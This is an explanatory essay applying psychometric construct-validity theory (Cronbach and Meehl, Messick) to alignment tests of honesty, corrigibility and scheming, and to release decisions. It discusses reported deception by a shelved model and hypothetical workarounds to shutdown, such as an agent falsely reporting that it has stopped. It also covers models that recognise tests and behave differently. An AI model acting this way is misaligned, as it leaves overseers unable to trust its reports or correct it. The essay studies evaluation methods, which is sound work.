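# Construct validity of alignment measurements, and the traits that resist measurement

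## How a trait becomes a number that decides a release

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of a trait, and acting on that interpretation. The idea comes from psychology, where people have tested intelligence for more than a century and still argue about what the tests measure. It matters for AI because developers now test language models for traits such as honesty before releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), developers use these tests to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to deploy with it. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests.

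Scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. Whether such scores, good or bad, measure the trait called "deception" is a question of construct validity.

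### Constructs, proxies and scores

Someone can pass a driving exam and still not be a good driver. Batalis (2026), a biochemist, uses this example in *What Did We Actually Measure?* while urging people to read AI safety tests as carefully as laboratory experiments. The example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

Being a good driver is a *construct*, a trait that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. In Britain, an examiner sits beside the candidate for about 40 minutes and counts faults, and the candidate passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious ones. This procedure is an *operational definition*, which defines a trait by how it is measured. The number of faults is the *score*, and it serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the construct. It is a decent proxy, since someone who cannot stop at a red light will fail.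 But the exam does not test how candidates drive when they are tired late at night, and candidates know that the examiner is watching them.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is honest, and counts how often it tells a user that it ran a search or a calculation when it didn't. Honesty is the construct and the rate of false reports is the proxy. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tracks a similar category, "lying about tools", along with others such as "misrepresenting work completion" and "concealed uncertainty". Low rates in all of these categories describe only the replies examined, and it takes a further inference to conclude that the model is honest.

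How well a measurement supports a claim depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a measurement, an evaluation and a claim. If a system answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the measurement is 75 percent. The evaluation interprets that score in context, for example as proficiency at competition algebra. The claim might be that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human. The paper also distinguishes constructs from *criteria*, which one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook. Olympiad results are reasonable evidence of accuracy on those exercises but weak evidence of human-level reasoning, which also includes common sense, adaptability and much else that Olympiad problems don't test.

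On this view, which owes much to the psychologist Samuel Messick, a test's validity depends on what people conclude from its score and do with it. A test that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrow one, so throwing it out would waste good evidence. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) turns the same framework into three questions for policymakers: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

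### Four alignment properties

An *alignment property* is a trait of a model that bears on whether it acts as intended. Four of them come up constantly.

*Honesty* means not trying to make people believe what one takes to be false. It differs from accuracy because an honest model can still be mistaken. A model can also be dishonest by using true sentences to mislead or by expressing confidence it lacks. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for instance by praising poor work or giving in to a user who is wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. *Corrigibility* is a model's readiness to let its legitimate overseers correct it, retrain it or switch it off, without resisting or working around them.

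*Scheming* is the most contested of the four words. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for this kind of behaviour, describes a scheming AI as one that "covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend". It notes that people have used the word for a range of phenomena, and narrows its own question to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. The narrower question is easier to test but covers less. A model that secretly pursued an unintended goal inside a customer's business, while leaving its developer's controls alone, would fit the broad definition but not the narrow one. Apollo Research is open about narrowing the term, unlike many people who use "honest" or "safe".

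### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All four properties are *propensities*, which concern what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do (its *capabilities*). For example, a model that can write a very convincing lie may never tell one. Anthropic makes the same distinction, describing a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm.

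To find out what a model can do, testers try to draw out its best performance, which they call elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure, and cites a test of hacking skill by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the testers raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), its performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still improving, so the score was a lower bound on the model's capability.

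No such simple rule exists for propensity. Pushing a model as hard as possible shows how it behaves under pressure, which may be worth knowing, but a developer also wants to know how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI says in a footnote that the playbook does not try to resolve how outside evaluators should test for misalignment or propensity.

A model's score also depends on how the tester summarizes repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a model that succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts at a task. Over three independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent, while the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The first figure matters more if the task is building a weapon, because one success is enough, while the second matters more if the task is telling the truth.

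### From trait to decision

Getting from a trait to a decision about a model takes roughly six steps: define the trait, write scenarios in which it could appear, run the model through them, score the answers, compare the scores with a threshold, and decide.

Defining the trait means saying what counts as having it. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects its users, requires a clearly defined construct, including what counts as a pass or a fail. For individual tasks, Anthropic recommends that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. This rule is sound for a coding task but harder to meet for honesty, because experts may well disagree about whether staying silent out of tact is deceptive.

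Testers then need scenarios, which they can write by hand, generate with another model, or take from real use. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply to them. The more conversations a test includes, the more likely it is to reveal a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs three times in 100,000 has about a 95 percent chance of appearing. One that occurs once in a million has less than a 10 percent chance, and it would almost certainly not appear in a few dozen hand-written scenarios.

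Running the model produces a transcript, the full record of what it wrote, which tools it used and, where the tester has access, how it reasoned. Results vary from run to run, so testers repeat each scenario. They also distinguish the transcript from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Someone testing honesty looks for a gap between the two.

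The transcripts are then scored by computer code, human graders or a *judge model*, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can mark down a good answer that takes an unexpected form. Human graders set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Judge models can score free-form text, which makes them the obvious choice for a trait like honesty, although they need checking against human graders. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, a judge built on GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply against 19 categories of unwanted behaviour, which produced a rate for each category.

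The result depends on what the judge can see. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the tested model's reasoning from the judge, their average error in predicting rates in real use rose only a little, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one would expect, since a judge can hardly tell whether a model hid its doubts without seeing whether it had any. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) also points to earlier findings that judges favour their own output, are swayed by the order of the answers, and may score unreliably on tasks they cannot solve themselves.

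Scoring can go badly wrong even when a task has a right answer. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI describes a case in which METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that relied on shortcuts in the test.

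The fifth step compares the score with a *release threshold*, the level of measured capability or behaviour at which a developer's own rules require safeguards or forbid release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", that duty begins during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This finding about Astra's capability called for stronger safeguards. The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet later that month instead concerned how the model tended to behave.

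People then decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. Their evidence includes more than the scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test suites, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for failures. Alignment testing also informs decisions before public release, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places it at the stage of internal deployment, before any customer has the model.

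### Three claims that need different evidence

OpenAI holds that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it. People who distrust this way of deciding tend to make three claims at once:

1. Deciding by measurable proxies leaves some behaviours out.
2. The omissions are not random. They lean in a particular direction.
3. The resulting decisions are worse than the available alternatives would produce.

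It is fairly easy to show that a test leaves something out by comparing the definition of the trait with the test's scenarios. Every test is finite, so this will always be true to some extent. The hard part is showing that the missing behaviours matter.

A list of gaps does not show that tests systematically miss certain behaviours. Showing that requires many tests, an independent account of the behaviours they ought to cover, and a feature that the missing ones share, such as being rare or slow to develop. If the omissions are random, different tests miss different things and adding tests gradually fills the gaps, but if they are systematic, every new test of the same kind has the same gap. Sheahan and Carroll report one result that is at least the right sort of evidence. Their predictions for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work missed by a factor about 37 times larger than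 for the rest. But this result comes from a single collection of mostly short chats, and the pattern may be specific to that collection.

Anyone who says the decisions are worse has to say what they are worse than, which might be decisions based on expert judgement, a written argument that the model is safe, or a longer wait. A heavily biased test can still lead to better decisions than an expert whose impressions are more biased, just as a driving exam that leaves out night driving may be a better basis for granting a licence than a chat with the examiner. The comparison also requires knowing how often each method let through a model that went on to do harm, and how often it held back one that would have done none. The second rate can't be observed, because nobody sees what an unreleased model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, would have done in public use.

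## Messick's theory of validity

Nobody can check a model's corrigibility score against its true corrigibility, because no independent record of it exists. Psychologists in the 1950s had the same problem with traits such as anxiety, and the theory that Salaudeen and colleagues apply to AI grew out of their attempts to deal with it.

Until then, psychologists had mostly judged a test by a single correlation between its scores and a criterion, an outside measure such as job performance. According to *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993), testers between 1920 and 1950 often treated this correlation as the whole of validity. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". That standard may be enough for an employer who only wants a prediction, but it fails when the criterion is no better than the test.

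### What gives a construct its meaning

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid, explaining that the patient seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A tester who watches whether patients count the dots in a drawing test has evidence of about the same quality, so it would be arbitrary to check the dot-counting against the psychiatrist's rating as if the rating were the truth.

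Their alternative is to work out what else should be true if the test measures the trait. Suppose scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. So the researcher gathers more results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If X measured ambition, it should also correlate with social class, career aims and values, but it hardly does. Together these results make anxiety a much better explanation than ambition, though none would settle the matter alone.

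Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of predicted relations a *nomological network*. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates the Greek word behind the term as "lawful". The network's laws can connect observable things with each other, a construct with observable things, or one construct with another. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network, so no single test defines it. Operationalism, by contrast, holds that a concept means nothing beyond the operations that measure it. People can even come to trust a later measure over the one they started with. Temperature originally meant how hot things feel, and people first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more regular than touch and fitted a physical theory of heat, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by feeling the object.

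A network can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which they define as irrelevant to creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does draw on creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower limit on the relevant share, which would then lie between 36 and 84 percent. A developer would tell readers far more by publishing limits like these for an honesty score than by simply calling the test valid.

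New constructs are a problem for this approach because a construct's meaning is "underdetermined" when researchers know few of the laws. Cronbach and Meehl admit, for example, that psychologists do not yet know precisely what anxiety is. Two people may also put the same word in different networks. If A counts only overt assault as aggression while B includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggression will convince A that it doesn't. Apollo Research's broad and narrow definitions of scheming could produce the same dispute.

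AI developers are borrowing a standard that psychologists themselves have seldom met. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use such a network to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Validity belongs to what people conclude and do

The committee that introduced construct validity in 1954 listed it as one of four types, each suited to a different kind of test. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, thought this division left validity fragmented. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats all validity as construct validity, which in his view covers both how people interpret scores and how they act on them.

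A score depends on the questions, who answers them and the circumstances, so nobody can validate a test once and for all. The same questions may support a conclusion about one group but not another. Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including that of groups, objects and institutions, a definition broad enough to include language models.

Justifying an action based on test scores takes more evidence than justifying an interpretation of them. Shepard gives the example of a readiness test that schools use to decide which children should wait a year before starting kindergarten. The school has to show both that scores correlate with later school performance and that low-scoring children do better after the extra year than they would have without it. The studies Shepard cites found no academic benefit from waiting and some emotional harm. By the same reasoning, a developer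 who holds back models with low honesty scores needs evidence that this leads to better outcomes than releasing them with safeguards.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick names two main threats to validity and expects to find both in every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that differences in scores come partly from something other than the construct.

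Irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores. Difficult wording in a chemistry exam gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of chemistry deserves, which Messick calls *construct-irrelevant difficulty*. *Construct-irrelevant easiness* raises scores instead, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test is given a piece they have already practised and plays it well even if they can't sight-read. What counts as irrelevant is often debatable. Skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant to a test of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power", which includes communication.

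*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information a test loses to irrelevant easiness. It studies job tests that allow an AI assistant, so a candidate without the relevant skill can paste in the question and submit the assistant's answer. If this works with probability *c*, and a candidate can do the human part of the task with probability *F*, then the candidate passes with probability *P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*. The question gives only 1 − *c*/*P* of the information about the candidate's skill that it would otherwise give. With *c* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.95, about 5 percent is left.

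The same arithmetic should hold for any alignment test that a model can pass for the wrong reason, such as *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model with no respect for oversight would still pass 90 percent of the time because it recognizes the test, a near-perfect score gives the developer very little evidence that a model respects oversight.

### One shutdown test and the six aspects

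Messick distinguishes six aspects of construct validity, which he treats as categories of evidence for a single judgement. To see what each adds, suppose a developer writes 200 short scenarios in which a model is working on a task and an operator tells it to shut down. The model accepts in 196 of them, a score of 98 percent. The developer concludes that the model is corrigible and plans to release it as an agent with light supervision.

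*Content* evidence concerns whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts. Shutdown requests are relevant, but none of the 200 scenarios covers correction, retraining or workarounds, which are also part of corrigibility. Messick wants testers to sample tasks by their importance in real use, so the developer should find out what operators do with agents. Perhaps they correct an agent's instructions fifty times for every time they switch it off. Shutdown might still matter most, and experts would have to judge how much weight it deserves.

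Several processes could produce the same 98 percent. The model may defer to legitimate oversight, it may do whatever the latest message tells it, or it may recognise the test. Messick calls evidence about which process is at work *substantive*. In human testing, researchers time people's responses or ask them to think aloud. With a model, the tester can read its reasoning, where it is available, and change the scenario. If the model shuts down just as readily when a stranger's web page tells it to, the test measures obedience rather than deference to legitimate oversight.

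The *structural* aspect is about scoring. An average lets good results in one area make up for bad results in another. Messick's example is an algebra placement test, in which strength in some skills can hide weakness in others. Suppose all four refusals came from the ten scenarios in which the model had nearly finished something valuable. The model would have refused in 40 percent of those scenarios, but the overall score of 98 percent would hide this. If one successful evasion could do serious harm, the developer should require a minimum score in every category of scenario.

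*Generalizability* is the extent to which a score holds across tasks, occasions, settings and graders. The planned agent will work for hours, but each scenario lasts only a few messages. Longer scenarios would be more realistic, but the developer could run fewer of them. Messick treats this conflict between depth and breadth as a problem that test designers have to negotiate. Here, many short scenarios and a dozen long ones might be a reasonable compromise.

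*External* evidence comes from relations with other measures and with behaviour outside the test. Shutdown scores should correlate with scores on tests of accepting correction, and less strongly with politeness scores. The classic way to check this is Campbell and Fiske's method, which measures each of several traits by the same set of methods. The developer could also look at what happened when staff stopped earlier agents mid-task.

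Finally, the *consequential* aspect covers what the score's label implies and what happens when people act on the score. A release committee may well assume that a "corrigibility score" measures the whole trait. It would have less reason to assume this if the label were "rate of compliance with shutdown requests". *On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in a journal of psychological assessment, similarly criticizes the label "resilience quotient" because people may take resilience to be one thing when research finds several dimensions. Using the score might help the developer catch a model that resists shutdown, but it might also do harm if the developer cuts back monitoring because 98 percent looks safe.

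The test is decent evidence for the narrow claim that the model usually stops when an operator plainly tells it to in a short exchange. It does not support calling the model corrigible. Messick doesn't require every kind of evidence in every case, but he does require a good argument for omitting any, and this developer has none for leaving out retraining.

### The four-cell matrix

Messick also arranges validity in a matrix. One side separates evidence from consequences, and the other separates interpreting a score from using it. For the shutdown test, the four cells would contain roughly these questions:

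| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity: does the score reflect corrigibility? | Construct validity, plus relevance and usefulness: does the score help to decide whether this agent needs close supervision? |
| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus value implications: what do people assume when they hear "corrigible"? | All of these, plus social consequences: what happens once supervision depends on the score? |

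Construct validity appears in every cell because Messick holds that a score's usefulness can't make up for getting its meaning wrong. He concedes that the cells overlap, because interpreting a score is already a way of using it and consequences are a form of evidence.

Shepard thinks the layout did damage. In 1993 she objected that investigators who begin with the meaning of the score never get as far as consequences. In a later article, *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) calls the matrix a mistake because it encouraged people to separate things that belong together. She would rather start from what people claim a testing practice will achieve, as the psychologist Michael Kane does in his argument-based approach to validation. The developer of the shutdown test would then begin with the plan for light supervision and list what has to be true for it to be safe. Retraining and workarounds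 would come up at the start, which seems better than filling in the cells in order.

### When harm counts against a score

Messick held that harm from using a test counts against its validity only when it happened because the test left out part of the construct or picked up something irrelevant. In his words, harm to people "should not be attributable to any source of test invalidity". He regarded harm that follows from an accurate description as a problem of social policy. According to Newton and Shaw (2016), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, many readers instead took him to be adding a concern for good consequences to the older concern for good measurement. On that reading, a test might be invalid simply because using it does harm.

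Messick worried mainly about people who score too low, such as a pupil whose poor reading hides what they know. With AI, a score that is too good is usually more dangerous, and it harms people other than the test-taker. The rule still applies, because a gap in a test can hide a model's resistance just as it can hide a pupil's competence.

Suppose the developer releases the model that scored 98 percent, and something goes wrong. Whether the harm counts against the score depends on how it came about:

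- An operator tells the model to stop a data transfer. It reports that it has stopped, but it has already scheduled the rest of the job to run overnight. No scenario checked for workarounds, so this is construct underrepresentation and counts against validity.
- The model ignores a real shutdown request, and an investigation finds that it complied during testing because it recognised the scenarios. This is construct-irrelevant easiness and also counts.
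- The model stops at once, just as the score predicted, halfway through updating a hospital's prescriptions, and leaves some patients with the wrong doses. The test was right about the model. The developer had failed to plan for interrupted work, and the harm does not count against validity.

Sometimes a developer accepts a risk and the harm occurs. A 2 percent refusal rate implies about 200 refusals in 10,000 shutdown requests. If operators see roughly that many, the score was accurate and the argument should be about the threshold. With only 200 test scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent, so as many as 500 refusals could still fit the result. A count of 2,000 would be too high to fit, and the developer should then look for something that the test missed or measured by mistake.

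Whether the score is valid also depends on what the developer claimed. If it had claimed only that the model stops when told to in short exchanges, the overnight transfer would not refute that interpretation of the score. But using the score to justify light supervision would still be invalid, because such a narrow claim never supported it. A developer that narrows its claim after an accident can't keep defending a decision that relied on the broader claim.

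The same reasoning applies when a developer holds back a model by mistake. If the shutdown notices were ambiguous and graders counted a request for clarification as a refusal, the low score reflects construct-irrelevant difficulty. A harmless release doesn't show that the score was valid either, because a model can't resist shutdown if nobody tries to switch it off.

Applying the rule requires tracing harm to its cause, but testers rarely study consequences at all. *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2025) reports that 5 to 20 percent of studies in recent reviews of health professions education included evidence about consequences, and describes most of that evidence as limited in scope and rigour.

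### The case for keeping consequences out of validity

Popham (1997) accepts that the consequences of testing matter but thinks Messick was wrong to make them part of validity. Newton and Shaw quote his warning that combining these distinct ideas "will not be symbiotic, it will be septic".

A presentation from NAGB, the board that oversees a national school assessment in the United States, imagines a very accurate test for a type of cancer, after which many people who test positive kill themselves. The deaths would be a good reason to change how doctors deliver results, but the test would detect cancer as well as before. William Mehrens, whom *On Consequential Validity* quotes, compares taking a patient's temperature with deciding how to treat the patient. If validity covered both, a thermometer would become less valid whenever a careless doctor used it. Cizek argues that Messick's definition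 is flawed because it combines what a score means with what people do with it. He calls gathering support for the meaning *validation* and for the use *justification*.

Decisions about releasing AI models give another reason to keep them apart. After a bad release, people need to know whether the testers measured badly or the managers took a foolish risk on a good measurement. A single verdict of "invalid" makes it easier for each group to blame the other.

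Still, Messick's rule is already consistent with much of Popham's position. In the cancer example, the harm follows from an accurate result, so Messick would not count it against validity either. Newton and Shaw also find Messick's later papers far closer to the traditional view than his early ones. The remaining dispute is largely about whose job it is to examine consequences. If consequences fall outside validation, a tester can stop once the meaning of the score seems settled, and unexpected harm may be the first sign that the test left something out.

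The two sides do disagree about some cases. The editorial describes a consultant who sets up a hiring system with tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the hiring decisions turn out much worse than expected from the tests' record, perhaps because managers misread or ignored the reports. On Popham's view, the tests are still valid and the managers need training. Messick's theory also applies to the managers' actual interpretations, which had no support. A release committee that misreads a safety report would be in the same position.

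Shepard replies instead that testers taught the word "valid" to courts, policymakers and the public, who take it to mean that a test is fit for its purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that they were related to job performance. The court said a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Shepard calls it a bait and switch to offer such audiences a narrower meaning now. A developer who advertised a "validated" safety score in Cizek's sense would be open to the same charge.

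Newton and Shaw conclude that specialists are no closer to agreeing on what "validity" means. Whether the word covers one question or both matters little to a release committee, as long as someone answers both.

### Does the trait exist?

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) raises a more radical objection. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, a test's usefulness and consequences do not affect whether it is valid. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh) similarly holds that a test is valid if the statement that its scores measure the attribute is true. A test could therefore be valid before anyone had evidence that it was.

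This view is attractive because correlations can arise for many reasons. Shepard repeats an example in which arm length correlated with packing speed only because of how far from the materials the examinees happened to sit. A network of correlations is harder to explain away than one, but it does not guarantee that a single thing called anxiety lies behind them.

On this definition, a test of general honesty is valid only if something in the model makes it more or less honest across situations. Training may instead have left the model with many separate habits, so that it is truthful about its tools but evasive about its own mistakes. In that case, no test of general honesty would be valid, however well its scores predicted behaviour, though tests of each habit could be.

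Developers can at least investigate causes more easily than psychologists can. They can copy a model, change its training and run the same test again. Suppose one change makes a model more willing to accept correction in ordinary work and also raises its shutdown score, while another change only makes the model better at spotting tests and leaves the score unchanged. The developer then has fairly direct evidence that corrigibility affects the score.

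Shepard objects that scores in the social sciences nearly always have several causes. If both intelligence and practice on similar questions raise someone's score, she argues, that should affect the test's validity. She takes the definition to work only when the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores. This reading seems too strict, because Borsboom and colleagues allow that a valid test may be biased or unreliable, and would have testers examine those faults separately. But calling a test valid is then a very weak claim. A shutdown test would be valid even if corrigibility caused only a small part of the variation in scores and recognition of the test caused the rest. A committee told only that the test was valid would be badly misled.

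Messick's theory handles this case better, since irrelevant variance lowers validity by degrees. It is weaker on whether the trait exists. His substantive evidence comes closest to addressing this, because it concerns the processes behind the answers, but favourable results can accumulate under all six headings without anyone asking whether the trait is one thing. The answer affects what the developer of the shutdown test should build next. If corrigibility is a single disposition, a broader test with one overall score makes sense. If accepting shutdown, correction and retraining are separate habits, each needs its own test, and the 98 percent figure applies only to accepting shutdown.

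## Why some alignment traits resist measurement

The developer of the shutdown test could fix some of its faults by writing more scenarios, but no amount of money would fix others. An obstacle to measurement is practical if time, money or better access to the model would remove it, and one of principle if they would not. A release committee without a good score for a trait needs to know which kind it faces, because waiting for a better test only makes sense if the obstacle is practical. Alignment traits are hard to measure for at least five reasons, most of which combine both kinds of obstacle.

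### When the definition depends on values

A corrigible model accepts correction from its *legitimate* overseers. Suppose thieves copy a model and try to retrain it, and it resists. Some people would call this a failure of corrigibility, since a model that judges the legitimacy of its overseers may wrongly decide that its developer is illegitimate. Others would say that the legitimate overseers want the model to resist thieves. Running the scenario many times would show how often the model resists, but not whether resisting counts as a failure of corrigibility.

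Research on human well-being has the same difficulty. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, defend Cronbach and Meehl's theory but object to how researchers apply it. They argue that psychologists check whether a questionnaire produces plausible correlations and avoid the philosophical question of what well-being is. Nearly everything correlates with well-being to some extent, so this check is easy to pass. If two questionnaires both correlated with money, health and relationships, but one made money look more important than relationships and the other did the reverse, both would probably count as valid, although at most one would have the proportions right.

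Statistics can also end up determining a test's content. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, includes the items "attentive", "alert" and "strong", but not joy, sadness or anxiety. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and shortened it using factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions behind many answers. Alexandrova and Haybron think no theory of well-being would have produced such a list. They want researchers to also check *normative validity*, which is whether a measure reflects what is important about the construct. The designers of an honesty test would then have to explain, for instance, why flattery should count for less than a false report about a tool.

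Disagreement about values is an obstacle in principle, because no amount of data can end it. It rules out a single corrigibility score that everyone is bound to accept, but a developer can still choose a definition of corrigibility, publish it and measure that. People who prefer another definition can then see what the score measures.

### Rare failures and untested situations

A model may accept thousands of routine corrections but resist the one that would end a project it has worked on for weeks. Testers looking for such a failure will often see none, so they need to know how much evidence a clean record provides.

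If the model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, it produces a clean record with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the tester can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a failure rate below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million. If the model fails once during testing, showing the one-in-1,000 rate takes roughly 4,700 trials.

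Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is high for a widely used model. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a week, it would fail 10,000 times a week.

Testers also tend to have fewer independent trials than they think. They may get to 3,000 trials by having a model write 100 variations on each of 30 scenarios. If the tested model treats all the variations on a scenario alike, they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10 percent.

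The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will meet. Suppose 99 percent of the situations in real use resemble the tests and 1 percent do not. The 3,000 clean trials show that the model fails less than 0.1 percent of the time in the familiar situations, but they put no limit on its failure rate in the unfamiliar ones, where it might fail every time. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1 percent, eleven times the bound the developer would report. Millions more trials of the familiar kind would only lower this figure to about 1 percent.

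Testers would struggle to cover the unfamiliar situations too. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that the number of samples needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If a situation has 10 features, such as who is asking and how much is at stake, and each feature can take three values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. With 20 features there are about 3.5 billion.

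People accept much less evidence about other machines. A few tests are enough to show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave in much the same way on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that nobody can assume this of a frontier model, and that a few severe exceptions may change the whole verdict on a trait like safety.

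The number of trials needed is a practical obstacle, and cheaper computing will make it easier to overcome. But counting test results alone cannot show how a model will behave in untested situations. To draw conclusions about those, testers have to assume something about the model, for instance that the same internal process governs its behaviour in tested and untested situations, and they need other evidence for that assumption. Some situations also cannot arise before release. No developer can responsibly give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so testers have to simulate the opportunity.

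### Models that recognise a test

A staged opportunity is informative only if the model treats it like a real one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) credit Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models which were which. They reported AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

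Li and colleagues used 12 models and 746 transcripts, many of them from newer tests, and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These numbers measure what models can recognize when asked. A score loses its meaning only if a model also considers the question unprompted and changes its behavior based on the answer. Evidence from late 2026 is contradictory on whether models do this.

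Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that accompanies a model) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from automated audits, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. This seems a serious omission. The audit would still be informative if the model only became a little more cautious, but badly misleading if the model would otherwise have misbehaved.

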